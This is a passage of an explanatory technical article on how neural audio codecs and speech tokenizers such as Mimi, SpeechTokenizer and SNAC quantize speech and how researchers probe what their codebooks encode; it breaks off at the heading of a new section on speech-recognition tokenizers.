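# Neural audio codecs and discrete speech tokenizers: what their tokens encode and how far they can be interpreted

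## What are neural audio codecs and speech tokenizers, and how can one study what their tokens mean?

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a short sequence of integers and rebuilds the sound from them. An encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with one or more integers called tokens, and a decoder turns the tokens back into a waveform. MP3 and Opus do a similar job with hand-designed signal processing, whereas a neural codec learns all three parts from recordings.

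Engineers first built neural codecs to save bandwidth. Researchers now also use the codecs' tokens in language models, which can process and generate them much as they do text. Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai, processes and produces speech this way, without first transcribing what the user says. "Speech tokenizer" is a broader term for any model that turns speech into discrete tokens for a language model, including models with no decoder to turn the tokens back into sound.

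Anyone can look up a text token and see the piece of spelling it represents, but a codec token such as 1,317 is a row number in a table of vectors learned during training. Nobody decided what that row should stand for, so finding out takes experiments.

### One second of speech

One example is Mimi, the codec used in Moshi and since adopted by other speech models. One second of speech at 24 kHz is a list of 24,000 numbers, called samples. Mimi's encoder passes this list through convolutional layers that shorten it by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, or 1,920 in total. The encoder therefore produces one vector, called a latent, for every 1,920 samples, or 80 ms of speech. Each latent contains 512 numbers, and the frame rate is 12.5 latents per second, or 12.5 Hz (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*).

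The quantizer then replaces each latent with eight tokens, each an integer from 0 to 2,047, so the second of speech becomes 100 integers. To reconstruct the sound, the decoder looks up the vector for each token, adds the eight vectors in each frame, and passes the sums through a network that mirrors the encoder and expands them back to 24,000 samples. The result resembles the original but does not match it sample for sample.

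Mimi's encoder includes a Transformer that draws on several seconds of earlier audio, so a latent and its tokens can reflect sounds from well before the 80 ms they cover. This matters when matching tokens to the speech sounds that occur at the same time.

Developers usually train the whole chain at once. In *SoundStream* (2021), Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues combined two pressures: a reconstruction loss, which penalizes differences between input and output, and an adversarial loss, for which a second network learns to tell the codec's output from real recordings while the codec learns to fool it. Neither loss mentions words, speakers or pitch. (Some codecs, Mimi among them, add distillation, which trains part of the codec to imitate another speech model.)

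Picking the nearest entry in a table is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so during training the encoder gets no signal about how to improve. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, explains the standard fix, the straight-through estimator, which passes gradients back as if the quantizer had left its input unchanged. An extra penalty, the commitment loss, keeps latents close to the table entries, so that this approximation does little harm.

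### Vector quantization, once and then repeatedly

Vector quantization replaces a vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. The list is the codebook, its entries are codewords, and the token is the index of the chosen codeword.

A single codebook soon becomes impractically large. Zeghidour and colleagues give the example of a codec that uses 6,000 bits per second to encode 75 latents per second, or 80 bits per latent. A single codebook would need 2^80 entries, roughly a million billion billion vectors.

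Residual vector quantization (RVQ) gets round this with a chain of small codebooks. The first codebook approximates the latent, the second approximates the error that the first one left, and so on down the chain. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries spend the same 80 bits and need only 8,192 stored vectors. With codebooks numbered from 0, as in *AURA* (2026) by Han, Wang and colleagues, the procedure for a latent v and N codebooks is:

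```
r_0     = v
c_i     = the codeword w in codebook i with the smallest ||r_i - w||²
r_(i+1) = r_i - c_i
v_hat   = c_0 + c_1 + ... + c_(N-1)
```

At each step the quantizer chooses the nearest codeword, subtracts it and passes on the remainder. The sum v_hat is what the decoder receives. Here is a toy version in two dimensions, with two codebooks of four entries each:

| Token | Codebook 0 | Codebook 1 |
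|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (2, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Suppose the latent is (2.6, −1.3). The nearest codeword in codebook 0 is (2, −2), which is token 1. Subtracting it leaves (0.6, 0.7). The nearest codeword in codebook 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which is token 0, and subtracting that leaves (0.1, 0.2). The token pair (1, 0) now represents the latent, and the decoder receives (2, −2) + (0.5, 0.5) = (2.5, −1.5). The second codebook reduces the error from 0.92 to 0.22. Each codebook stores four vectors, so the eight vectors give sixteen possible sums.

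For the latent (−1.4, 2.6), codebook 0 gives token 2, which leaves a remainder of (0.6, 0.6), and codebook 1 gives token 0 again. The two latents are in opposite corners of the plane but share a codebook 1 token, because that token represents a correction to the codebook 0 entry. Volhejn found the same effect in a small model trained on pictures of clothes, where one second-level code changed two pictures in different ways.

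The example also shows that RVQ itself does not assign different kinds of information, such as words and voice, to different codebooks. Each codebook simply removes as much of the remaining error as it can, measured as distance between vectors. If a codec does separate words from voice, the separation comes either from the training data and losses or from a deliberate design choice. Mimi's designers, for example, kept codebook 0 separate from the chain, so only codebooks 1 to 7 form an RVQ.

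Zeghidour and colleagues used a training method they call quantizer dropout, which matters for later experiments. They picked a random number of codebooks for each training example and switched off the rest, so the decoder learned to work from the first few codebooks alone. Mimi is trained this way too. Quantizer dropout makes partial decoding, which means rebuilding audio from only the first k codebooks, a reasonably fair test. Without it, bad sound from three codebooks might only mean that the decoder was never trained on such input.

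### How many bits

The size of the token stream follows from three numbers:

bitrate = frame rate × number of codebooks × bits per token

The number of bits per token is the base-2 logarithm of the codebook size. Mimi's codebooks have 2,048 = 2^11 entries, so each token takes 11 bits. At 12.5 frames per second and 8 tokens per frame, the bitrate is 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second. Kyutai's *Model Card for Mimi* gives the same figure. The raw waveform, at the usual 16 bits per sample, takes 384,000 bits per second.

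*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings of several dozen codecs. These four show the range, and the tokens per second can be calculated from the other columns.

| Codec | Frame rate (Hz) | Codebooks | Entries per codebook | Tokens per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 | 2,048 | 100 | 1,100 |
| SNAC | 12, 23 and 47 | 3 | 4,096 | 82 | 984 |
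| SpeechTokenizer | 50 | 8 | 1,024 | 400 | 4,000 |
| EnCodec, largest setting | 75 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,400 | 24,000 |

SNAC runs each of its three codebooks at a different frame rate, so its total bitrate is the sum of the bitrates of the three codebooks. For all of these codecs, the bitrate limits how much information the tokens can carry. A second of Mimi tokens can carry at most 1,100 bits, shared among the words, voice, pitch and background noise.

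### What a speech language model does with the tokens

A speech language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, as a text model does. The main difficulty is the length of audio sequences. Défossez and colleagues note that a second of English speech corresponds to three or four text tokens but 100 Mimi tokens, so five minutes of audio would take 30,000 prediction steps. The simplest approach is to put the tokens from all codebooks into one long sequence, despite the computation this requires. Moshi instead uses a large Transformer that takes one step per frame and a small one that predicts the frame's eight tokens, each conditioned on those before it. Moshi also predicts text for its own side of the conversation, just ahead of the matching audio.

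According to Volhejn, Moshi's training loss weights codebook 0 a hundred times as heavily as the others. Papers number the codebooks differently, which causes confusion. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) numbers Mimi's codebooks from 1 to 8, while *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) numbers them from 0 to 7.

### Where "semantic" and "acoustic" come from

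Mimi's codebook 0 is called "semantic" and the others "acoustic". The terms go back to *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022), a Google system that continued a recording from a prompt of a few seconds. It used two separate tokenizers, SoundStream for acoustic tokens and one based on w2v-BERT, a speech model trained without transcripts, for semantic tokens. To get the semantic tokens, the team ran k-means clustering on the vectors from one of w2v-BERT's middle layers and used each vector's cluster number as its token.

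They compared the semantic and acoustic tokens on reconstruction quality and ABX error rate. For reconstruction, a program called ViSQOL estimated how similar the audio rebuilt from the tokens sounded to the original. The ABX error rate measures how well a representation separates speech sounds. Given two recordings of "bit" and one of "bet", for example, it measures how often one "bit" lies closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit". At 6,000 bits per second, the semantic tokens had an error rate of 6.2% across speakers, compared with 26.6% for the acoustic tokens. The acoustic tokens gave better reconstructions, scoring 3.9 on ViSQOL compared with 1.4 for the semantic tokens. A language model they trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker's voice and the sound of the room but often babbled.

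The comparison behind the word "semantic" measured how well tokens distinguish "bit" from "bet", which is a difference in speech sounds. Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Audio Tokens*, say that "phonetic" would describe these tokens better, but they keep the established word. They also think the split between semantic and acoustic tokens has become less clear, since codecs such as Mimi now mix both kinds in one token stream. The names reflect how the tokens were trained and are a poor guide to what they contain.

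### The contrast with continuous encoders

Instead of a codec, a speech model can use an encoder trained on unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM, as its front end. Codecs and these three encoders all read raw waveforms, so it is inaccurate to describe the choice as one between symbols and raw sound, as people sometimes do. Among the well-known encoders, only Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, reads spectrograms instead. A codec must represent everything it passes on as discrete tokens, whereas the encoders output continuous vectors.

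HuBERT outputs continuous vectors, but it is easy to mistake for a discrete tokenizer because its training uses discrete labels. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted short frames of speech into 100 clusters, and in a later round 500, then hid stretches of the audio and trained the model to predict which clusters the hidden frames belonged to. The clusters are only training targets. The trained model takes a waveform and outputs a vector every 20 ms, with 768 numbers in the smallest version. This amounts to 38,400 real numbers per second, compared with 100 integers per second for Mimi, and because the numbers are continuous, there is no bitrate formula that limits how much information they can hold.

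Clustering HuBERT's continuous outputs gives tokens, and reading a codec's latents before the quantizer gives continuous vectors. Comparing those latents with the codec's own tokens isolates the effect of quantization, because both come from the same encoder. A gap between Mimi's tokens and WavLM's vectors is much harder to interpret, because the two models differ in training objective and frame rate as well as in quantization, and any of these could cause it.

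### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct method is to measure association by counting how often each token coincides with particular speech sounds, speakers or pitch levels in a labelled recording. Mutual information measures this association as I(Z; T) = H(Z) − H(Z | T), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(Z | T) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the token. Dividing by H(Z) gives the share of the uncertainty that the token removes, between 0 and 1. When the labels are speech sounds, this share is called phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI). For example, if there are two equally common sounds, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If each token goes with one of them 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the PNMI is 0.53.

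Counting how often tokens occur with labels requires no extra model that could distort the result, but it requires a lot of data. A token that appears only once in the sample predicts its label perfectly, which is not evidence that the token encodes that label. Rare tokens are hard to avoid when codebooks are combined, since just two Mimi codebooks have over four million possible combinations. The counts also reflect peculiarities of the corpus. If each speaker reads different sentences, a token that tracks the speaker will seem to track words.

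A **probe** is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a known property from a frozen model's representation. Unlike counting, a probe can combine many numbers or codebooks at once. But because the probe is itself trained, a high score may reflect what the probe learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be interpreted without something to compare it with.

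Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) give a decent example of comparing probe scores with baselines in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*. They probed Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that takes in 40 ms slices of raw waveform with no separate audio encoder, using the training part of TIMIT, a small corpus of read English. For 57 speech sounds, the probe on the best layer scored 0.646 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare and common classes equally. Always guessing the most common sound scored 0.003, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored around 0.015. They tested on speakers who were not in the probe's training data, so it could not rely on familiar voices.

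Shuffled labels are related to the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) gives an example from text, in which every word is given one of 17 arbitrary labels, as many as there are parts of speech, to test whether the probe can learn those too. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the arbitrary one. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is why most researchers prefer linear ones.

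An untrained network is another useful baseline, since even random layers pass on much of the signal. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, probed the audio encoder of Phi-4-multimodal for four emotions. On one corpus, no layer got past 52% accuracy, which is above the 25% expected from guessing but below what an untrained version of the same encoder achieved.

Low probe scores can also mislead. In Gemma, a linear probe for pitch explained none of the variance at the input embeddings and 93% of it four layers later. Those layers receive only the embeddings as input, so the embeddings must already have contained the pitch information in a form that a linear probe could not decode. A failed probe shows little more than that this type of probe could not detect the property at that point in the model.

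**Interventions.** To learn whether a system uses some information, one has to change that information and observe the effect. With a codec, one can replace the tokens of one codebook, decode the result, and listen to it. Inside a language model, researchers swap an internal state for the state from another recording, push it in a chosen direction, or erase a property from it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) states that erasing information a speech model relies on should make its performance collapse, while erasing information it doesn't rely on should have no effect.

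A model's representations can contain information the model does not use, because training only rewards what lowers the loss. A property can be present because it correlates with something useful, or because training did not reward removing it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers erased properties that probes had read easily from a text model, and the model's performance did not necessarily drop much.

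Han and colleagues gave a language model the features of X-Codec, a general audio codec, for both ears of a simulated listener, and trained it to answer questions about where sounds came from. With two sources playing, its left/right answers stayed at chance. But the codec had kept the information, since accuracy rose above chance when they either added the difference between the two ears as an explicit input or trained the model to describe both sources before answering.

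Peng and Nuchged report a milder version for prosody in four models with continuous encoders. They tested eleven combinations of model and contrast, such as question against statement. In eight, the correct category was clearly readable from the late layers. In seven, the model still did worse from the audio than from a transcript that described the prosody in words. Pushing the internal state towards a category made the model choose that category more often, so the signal can drive the output. But the push had this effect across clips in general and did not restore the correct answer for each one.

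Interventions can also mislead, because the edit may put the system in a state that it would never reach by itself. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* had to switch off one part of its erasure method because that part made the model collapse for reasons unrelated to the erased information. The collapse could have been mistaken for proof that the model relied on that information.

A codec's decoder uses the tokens to make sound, while a language model uses them to predict what comes next, and a result about one use need not hold for the other. In an informal test involving both, Volhejn gave a language model Mimi's codebook 0 tokens from a real recording and had it generate the remaining codebooks. Two attempts produced different voices speaking the same words. Volhejn concludes that the semantic tokens are invariant to the voice. The test supports only the weaker claim that these tokens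 determine the words but let the language model generate different voices. They could still contain information about the original speaker that the language model didn't use, and a probe could test for this.

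## How do Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and SNAC divide the signal among their codebooks?

Residual quantization alone does not put words in one codebook and voice in another, so a codec that separates them needs an extra training signal. SpeechTokenizer and Mimi train codebook 0 to imitate a teacher, a self-supervised speech encoder, which is HuBERT for SpeechTokenizer and WavLM for Mimi. The two codecs differ in what they pass to the remaining codebooks, which affects how to interpret almost every later experiment on them. SNAC has no teacher, and its codebooks run at different rates.

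### SpeechTokenizer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *SpeechTokenizer* to produce a single set of tokens that a language model could learn easily and a decoder could turn back into good audio. AudioLM had needed two tokenizers to do this. SpeechTokenizer builds on EnCodec, an earlier neural codec with a plain residual chain. Its encoder downsamples 16 kHz audio by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8 (320 in total), giving 50 latents per second. HuBERT, the teacher model, also produces 50 vectors per second, so its vectors line up with SpeechTokenizer's latents frame by frame.

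SpeechTokenizer also replaced the LSTM at the end of EnCodec's encoder, a recurrent network that reads the audio forwards, with one that reads it in both directions. This made the words easier to recover from codebook 0, but it also means a token can depend on speech that comes after it, so the encoder can't run live on a conversation.

For each training clip, three seconds cut from the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech, the team ran HuBERT on the same audio. A learned linear map converts codebook 0's output to the size of HuBERT's vectors, and an extra loss term rewards similarity between the two. Most distillation losses compare the vectors one frame at a time. Zhang and colleagues compared them one dimension at a time. Each dimension traces a curve over the 150 frames of a clip, and the loss is low when the student's curve has the same shape as the teacher's:

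```
L_distill = -(1/D) × sum over d of  log σ( cos( (A q)[:, d], s[:, d] ) )
```

Here q is the output of codebook 0 for the whole clip, A is the linear map, s is HuBERT's output, D is the number of dimensions in s, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A small speech recognizer using the codebook 0 tokens got 15.6% of words wrong when the codec was trained with this loss and 21.1% when it was trained with a frame-by-frame version.

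Codebook 0 still picks the nearest codeword, as in plain RVQ. The loss trains the encoder to arrange its latents so that the coarse differences codebook 0 can capture also appear between HuBERT's vectors. Codebooks 1 to 7 then quantize the remainder with no teacher. Zhang and colleagues expected this remainder to hold timbre (the sound of a particular voice) and prosody.

The loss doesn't penalize voice information in codebook 0 or speech sounds in the other codebooks, so the separation depends on codebook 0 being small (10 bits per frame) and on the teacher's vectors mostly representing speech sounds. Zhang and colleagues tried three teachers. With HuBERT's ninth layer, transcribing the tokens to text got 12.7% of words wrong, the lowest error rate of the three. The average of all HuBERT's layers gave 15.6%, but audio rebuilt from codebook 0 alone was more intelligible. They suspect that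 the average contains some timbre, which would reduce the conflict between distillation and reconstruction. HuBERT's cluster numbers gave the highest error rate, 34.1%, probably because clustering had discarded detail.

The main results, for the version taught by the average of the layers, are these:

| Tokens | Words wrong when a small recognizer reads the tokens | Words wrong in the rebuilt audio | Speaker similarity to the original |
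|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 500 clusters | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.77 |
| EnCodec, codebook 0 | 61.5% | 38.3% | 0.92 |
| EnCodec, codebooks 0–7 | 30.9% | 5.1% | 0.98 |
| SpeechTokenizer, codebook 0 | 15.6% | 9.6% | 0.74 |
| SpeechTokenizer, codebooks 0–7 | 16.0% | 5.0% | 0.97 |

Distillation clearly changed the first codebook. EnCodec's keeps much of the voice but loses many of the words, and SpeechTokenizer's does the reverse. I would be more cautious about interpreting the individual columns.

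The recognizer did slightly worse with all eight codebooks than with one, even though adding seven codebooks cannot remove information about the words. The first column therefore measures how easily a small network can extract the words from the tokens, as well as how much information about them the tokens contain. Zhang and colleagues give no similarity score for two unrelated speakers, so it is hard to say how much of the voice remains at a score of 0.74. All of these tests used LibriSpeech, which also supplied the codec's training data.

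Zhang and colleagues also measured PNMI on TIMIT. SpeechTokenizer's codebook 0 scored 0.71, compared with 0.43 for HuBERT's clusters and 0.28 for EnCodec's codebook 0. SpeechTokenizer's lead over HuBERT may come partly from having 1,024 possible tokens instead of 500, because using finer categories tends to raise the score. EnCodec's codebook also has 1,024 tokens, but more than 600 of them never occurred in the test.

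Their last test is the most informative about the later codebooks. They combined codebook 0 from one person's recording with later codebooks from a different person saying something else, then decoded the mixture. When they used only codebook 1 from the second speaker and left out codebooks 2 to 7, 2.6% of the words came out wrong and the similarity to the second speaker was 0.72. With codebooks 1 to 3 the figures were 11.7% and 0.80, and with codebooks 1 to 7 they were 35.4% and 0.82.

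Zhang and colleagues count the middle setting as successful voice conversion and conclude that the separation works. But over a third of the words did not survive the full swap, and they should have if codebook 0 held the words and the other seven held only the voice. The later codebooks may carry speech sounds from the second speaker's sentence, or they may hold corrections to codewords that are no longer there, as in the toy example where one codebook 1 token served two opposite corners of the plane. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

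### Mimi

Moshi has to listen and speak at the same time, so its codec, Mimi, cannot wait for later audio. Every convolution and Transformer in Mimi uses only present and past audio. WavLM, the teacher model, also uses later audio, but Défossez and colleagues needed it only during training, so the finished codec can still run live.

WavLM produces 50 vectors per second and Mimi 12.5, so the team averaged WavLM's output over windows of eight vectors, moving the window four vectors at a time. Each target summarizes about 160 ms. They found that including later frames in the window was critical for performance. Codebook 0 is therefore trained towards a target that partly describes sound the encoder has not yet received.

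The loss is simpler than SpeechTokenizer's. A linear map takes codebook 0's output to WavLM's 1,024 dimensions, and the loss is the cosine distance between the two vectors in each frame:

```
L_distill = average over frames t of  1 - cos( A q[t], s[t] )
```

An eight-layer Transformer between Mimi's convolutions and its quantizer helps the encoder imitate WavLM, which is itself a large Transformer. Mimi's Transformer has a context of 250 frames, which the Moshi paper gives as 20 seconds in one place and 10 seconds in another. The 10-second figure is right if the frames are counted before the encoder's last step, which halves the rate from 25 to 12.5 per second.

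The team first tried SpeechTokenizer's arrangement, with the distilled codebook first in a chain of eight. Codebook 0 became much better at distinguishing speech sounds, but the audio got worse. They hypothesized that this was because the later codebooks have to encode the error left by codebook 0. Training codebook 0 to match WavLM would make its codewords approximate the latent less accurately, so the later codebooks would have to use their bits to correct the error. The team therefore separated codebook 0 from the chain and ran the other seven codebooks in parallel with it, as a chain of their own. The decoder receives the sum of the two outputs.

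The ablations below, in which the team removed one component at a time, show what this improved. The ABX error rate is measured on codebook 0 only, and the listener score runs from 0 to 100.

| Version of Mimi | ABX error | Listener score |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation, one chain of eight | 23.3% | 65.9 |
| Distillation, one chain of eight | 6.5% | 57.8 |
| Distillation, codebook 0 separate (full design) | 8.1% | 64.0 |
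| Full design without the encoder's Transformer | 10.8% | 59.7 |
| Full design without the decoder's Transformer | 8.1% | 48.4 |
| Full design, quantizer always switched on | 8.0% | 68.3 |

Distillation in a single chain lowered audio quality by about eight points. The split recovered six of them but slightly raised ABX error. Twenty listeners each rated 30 clips, and their scores have margins of just under two points either way, too wide to show whether the full design or the version without distillation sounds better. The ABX test used sounds from the same speaker, which is easier than AudioLM's test across speakers, so the two papers' error rates are not comparable.

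The last row is about how often training uses the quantizer. In the full design, half of the training clips skip it, so the decoder receives their unquantized latents. This raised the automatic ViSQOL score from 2.45 to 2.82, but listeners did not prefer the result.

ViSQOL and listener scores diverged more when the training losses changed. All the versions in the table had used both a reconstruction loss and an adversarial loss. The team then dropped the reconstruction loss, keeping the adversarial loss and a "feature" loss that compares how the adversarial network responds to the original and to the copy. ViSQOL fell to 1.84, while the listener score in a separate test rose from 58.8 to 81.0. The ABX error barely changed, from 8.1% to 8.7%. Volhejn also describes Mimi as using an adversarial loss in place of a spectral one.

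Training with an adversarial loss pushes the decoder to produce audio that sounds real, so it may fill in plausible sound when tokens are missing. A natural-sounding voice decoded from only two or three codebooks is therefore weak evidence that those codebooks contained the voice.

Défossez and colleagues ran the same ABX test on SpeechTokenizer, whose codebook 0 had an error rate of 3.3%. SpeechTokenizer has some advantages over Mimi in this test, since its encoder uses later audio and its codebook 0 carries 50 × 10 = 500 bits per second, compared with 12.5 × 11 = 137.5 for Mimi's. SemantiCodec, another codec that combines semantic and acoustic information, had an error rate of 42.2%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

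### Serial and parallel chains

Leaving out some learned projections, the difference between SpeechTokenizer and Mimi comes down to what codebook 1 receives. With v for the latent and c_0 for the codeword from codebook 0:

```
SpeechTokenizer (serial):   r_1 = v - c_0
Mimi (parallel):            r_1 = v
```

From codebook 1 onwards, both are ordinary residual chains. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* describes this structure for Mimi, where codebooks 0 and 1 each approximate the unquantized latent directly, and codebooks 2 to 7 encode the errors left by the chain that starts at codebook 1.

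In the earlier toy example, codebook 1 received only the remainder (0.6, 0.7), which doesn't show what corner of the plane the latent was in. In Mimi's arrangement, codebook 1 would receive the latent (2.6, −1.3) itself and would have to record the corner again to approximate the latent well.

Mimi's codebook 1 should contain information about speech sounds, because they account for a lot of the variation in a speech signal. People sometimes call this "leakage", which is misleading for Mimi because it implies that phonetic information escaped from the codebook where it belonged, when the designers had removed the subtraction that might have kept it out of the acoustic chain. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* describes the acoustic codebooks as trained to retain acoustic information, which is fair if acoustic information includes the sound of a vowel. Finding speech sounds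 in SpeechTokenizer's codebook 1 would be more surprising, but it wouldn't prove a fault, since 1,024 codewords can only approximate the sound in each frame.

In an informal experiment, Volhejn trained a language model on 31 of the 32 codebooks available in the released Mimi, leaving out codebook 0. When prompted with two lines of a poem, the model continued with speech that Volhejn could mostly transcribe, a mix of real English words and invented ones. The acoustic chain can therefore carry recognizable words without codebook 0. The proportion of real words rose with codebook 0 restored, so distillation seems to have made the words easier for a language model to learn.

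The design allows this overlap but doesn't fix how much occurs. The decoder gets the sum of the outputs from codebook 0 and the acoustic chain, and the chain has only 77 bits per frame, so training may discourage it from repeating what codebook 0 supplies. The Moshi paper doesn't show how much overlap remains, because it reports ABX only for codebook 0.

### SNAC

Siuzdak, Grötschla and Lanzendörfer (2024), in *SNAC*, divide the signal by time scale. Their argument is that sound has structure at several speeds, from fine acoustic detail to prosody and meaning, and that a codec wastes bits if it describes the slow parts as often as the fast ones. SNAC is a serial residual chain like SpeechTokenizer's, with one change. Before looking up a codeword, each codebook averages the remainder over a group of neighbouring frames, and afterwards it repeats the chosen codeword across the group. The size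 of the group is the codebook's stride. For the speech version the strides are 4, 2 and 1:

```
r_0 = v
for codebook i = 0, 1, 2 with stride W = 4, 2, 1:
    p       = average of r_i over each group of W frames
    c_i     = nearest codeword to each p, repeated W times
    r_(i+1) = r_i - c_i
```

Suppose each latent is a single number, four consecutive frames are 3, 5, 4 and 8, and the codebooks contain every whole number. Codebook 0 encodes the average of all four, which is 5, and subtracting it from each leaves −2, 0, −1 and 3. Codebook 1 encodes the average of each consecutive pair, −1 and 1, and subtracting those leaves −1, 1, −2 and 2. Codebook 2 encodes each of these four numbers separately. The four frames therefore use one token from codebook 0, two from codebook 1 and four from codebook 2.

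The bitrate follows from the same pattern. The encoder shortens 24 kHz audio by a factor of 2 × 4 × 8 × 8 = 512, which gives 46.9 latents per second. Dividing by the strides of 4, 2 and 1 gives token rates of 11.7, 23.4 and 46.9 Hz, which the paper rounds to 12, 23 and 47. Each codebook 0 token covers 4 × 512 = 2,048 samples, or about 85 ms, and comes with six finer tokens, so the three codebooks together produce 82 tokens per second. Each codebook has 4,096 = 2^12 entries, so a token takes 12 bits and the bitrate is 82 × 12 = 984 bits per second.

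Mimi uses 88 bits for every 80 ms, close to SNAC's 84 bits for every 85 ms. But Mimi's eight tokens all describe the same 80 ms frame, whereas each SNAC token from codebook 2 describes about 21 ms at a specific position within the 85 ms step.

SNAC's training does not require codebook 0 to hold slow properties, such as the speaker's voice or the overall pitch, or codebook 2 to hold fast ones, such as consonants, because its losses reward only realistic and accurate audio. Averaging does prevent codebook 0 from recording differences that cancel out within a group of four latents. However, the encoder could learn to represent a brief click with a value that stays constant across all four latents, and codebook 0 would then record the click. An 85 ms step is also about as long as many speech sounds, so even a codebook limited to slow changes could follow a good part of the phonetic content.

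A few other features of SNAC matter for anyone who wants to study it:

- The speech version is purely convolutional, so each token depends on a fixed window of nearby audio and is easier to match with individual sounds than a Mimi token.
- The decoder adds random noise, scaled according to its input, after each upsampling step. The same tokens can therefore give slightly different audio each time.
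- Siuzdak and colleagues do not mention quantizer dropout, so partial decoding may not be a fair test of SNAC's codebooks.

The SNAC paper's tests measure sound quality. In an ablation on general audio at 44 kHz, the multi-scale version scored 4.00 on ViSQOL at 2.6 kilobits per second, while a version with all its codebooks at one speed scored 3.89 at 3.1 kilobits per second. In a listening test on ten speech samples, SNAC did better than EnCodec and DAC. These results support the claim that varying the speed saves bits, but they don't show which properties of speech the codebooks at each speed encode.

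No study seems to have tested SNAC's three codebooks separately for words, voice or prosody, although a broad comparison of codecs may include such a test. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features for speech sounds, laughter and speaker gender, but these were inside the language model of CosyVoice3, which uses a different tokenizer. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) cites SNAC, but it is also about changing a language model's internal activity, which would not show what each of the codec's codebooks encodes. For now, any claim that SNAC's coarse tokens carry the meaning or melody of speech is a guess based on its architecture.

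### How language models use the division

Language models built on these codecs usually treat the codebooks according to their intended roles. Zhang and colleagues' text-to-speech model predicts SpeechTokenizer's codebook 0 from the text, one token at a time. A second network then fills in codebooks 1 to 7, guided by a short recording of the target voice. On voices that neither model had trained on, it got 6.5% of words wrong, compared with 7.9% for VALL-E, an earlier system with a similar two-part design that uses EnCodec's tokens. Its speaker similarity was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for VALL-E.

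Défossez and colleagues tested whether the extra weight on codebook 0 in Moshi's training loss helps. They had the model continue three-second recordings, transcribed the results and used a small text model to score how improbable the transcripts were, so lower scores are better. The heavier weight lowered the score from 4.09 to 3.65. Letting the acoustic tokens lag one frame behind codebook 0 had already lowered it from 4.36 to 4.12. Having Moshi predict its own words as text alongside the audio helped far more, lowering the score from 3.65 to 2.77. So even with a distilled codebook, Moshi gets much of its linguistic coherence from predicting text.

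SNAC has no distilled codebook, but its slow codebook lets a model cover more audio with the same number of tokens. According to the project's page on PyPI, the Python package index, a model with room for 2,048 tokens could cover about three minutes of audio at roughly 10 coarse tokens per second. This applies only if the model handles the coarse tokens separately. If all 82 tokens per second go into one sequence, 2,048 tokens cover only 25 seconds.

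*MARS6* (Baas, Scholtz and colleagues, 2025) uses two decoders. The larger one takes a single step for each group of seven SNAC tokens, and the smaller one generates the seven in order: one from codebook 0, two from codebook 1 and four from codebook 2. The model tended to get stuck repeating the same acoustic token. Baas and colleagues say this problem led earlier researchers to add semantic tokens. MARS6 instead adds a penalty for repetition in codebook 0.

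How a token sounds also depends on the decoder. Hugging Face's *SNAC 24 kHz — Hindi*, a community model for Orpheus-style text-to-speech systems, retrains SNAC's decoder on Hindi speech and keeps the encoder and codebooks frozen. Existing SNAC tokens work with it unchanged, but the new decoder may render them differently.

### Other codecs and current use

All three designs can be compared with EnCodec and DAC (which some papers call RVQGAN). Both use a plain residual chain, and *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) notes that neither was trained on a semantic task. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) sorts tokenizers by training objective, and classes EnCodec as acoustic, HuBERT's clusters as semantic and SpeechTokenizer as a mixture. In that scheme, Mimi is a mixture like SpeechTokenizer, and SNAC is acoustic like EnCodec.

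Several models besides Moshi use Mimi. In October 2025, Volhejn listed Sesame's CSM, VoXtream and LFM2-Audio among them. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (November 2026), Ballier, Saloev and colleagues named Moshi, Sesame and the speech translation system Hibiki. SNAC appears mainly in text-to-speech systems such as MARS6. The CosyVoice models use tokenizers trained on speech recognition, which divide the signal in another way.

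## What do tokenizers trained on speech recognition keep, and what do they discard?

Mimi and SpeechTokenizer learn to reconstruct audio, with a teacher shaping codebook 0. A supervised semantic tokenizer learns to transcribe speech instead, and its basic training doesn't reward preserving the sound. But like SpeechTokenizer's distillation, this training doesn't penalize keeping information beyond the words, so only measurement can show how much of the speaker's voice, mood and pitch remains in the tokens.

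### Putting a quantizer inside a speech recognizer

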